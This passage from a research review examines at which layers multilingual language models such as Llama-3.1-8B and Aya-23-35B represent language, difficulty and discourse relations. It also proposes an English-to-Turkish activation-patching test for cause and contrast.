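| Model (32 layers) | Finding | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probes for the difficulty of maths problems transfer best between languages | About 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patches start to transfer content between languages | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most influential translation heads | 13–14 |
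| Llama-3-8B | Patches at the last token flip "able" and "unable" | About 15 |

The first row comes from the probes of Civelli and colleagues. The four results agree although the tasks have little in common, but all of them concern the last token of a prompt. The layers around 15 of 32 may be where information from the rest of the text reaches that token, whether or not that information has the same form in every language.

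This could also explain why the discourse probes on Aya-23-35B levelled off earlier, at layers 10 to 15 of 40. Those probes used attention scores from all the words in both spans, so they could pick up a relation at the connective before it reached the end of the text. In Llama-3-8B, patches at the connective worked at earlier layers than patches at the last token.

The two kinds of evidence conflict most clearly over language. Kim and Lee's probes could identify the language of a text in nearly every layer, but steering worked well in only some of them. Qian and Scherrer found a similar mismatch in Gemma. Fifty features from a sparse autoencoder captured over 90% of the difference between Norwegian and Swedish states at layers 24 and 25 of 34, yet changing such features didn't change the output language. At layer 16, by contrast, the average difference between states switched the output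 to English, but no small set of features could reproduce the effect.

High probe accuracy in late layers is also weak evidence that the model still uses the property there. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for difficulty remained accurate up to about layer 30 of 32 when they were trained and tested on the same language. By then, much of the model's next output has usually been determined, and a probe may be detecting a by-product of that process.

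### Patching a relation from English into Turkish

None of these experiments patched a discourse relation from one language into another. Miao and Kan leave other languages to future work, and Bhattacharyya and Wein tested only English. Boguraev and colleagues came closest. Some of their patches changed the hidden state of "because" and its translations, but they swapped the gender of the person in the sentence, and the relation stayed causal throughout.

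Their method could be adapted to discourse relations. In Turkish, "Çok çalıştı, bu yüzden sınavı" ("He studied hard, so … the exam") would continue with "geçti" ("passed"), but with "ama" ("but") in place of "bu yüzden", it would continue with "geçemedi" ("couldn't pass"). Researchers could learn a direction from English sentences with "so" and "yet", swap the two Turkish sentences' values along it, and check whether the model's predicted endings switch too. Both endings begin with "geç", so the test would have to compare the probabilities of whole words.

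The English sentences would need to include some with negative first clauses, such as "He never studied, so he failed". Otherwise the method might find a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones, rather than one for the relation. In "He never studied, yet he passed", the contrast comes with the good outcome, so only a direction for the relation would work with both positive and negative first clauses. Testing random directions of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

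Running this test at each of the 40 layers of Aya-23-35B would show whether the model uses a shared direction for cause and contrast, and at which layers. If swaps at the connective worked best around layer 15 and swaps at the last token around layer 20, the best layer would depend on the token. If both worked best at the same layer, that would be much better evidence that particular layers specialise in shared discourse relations.
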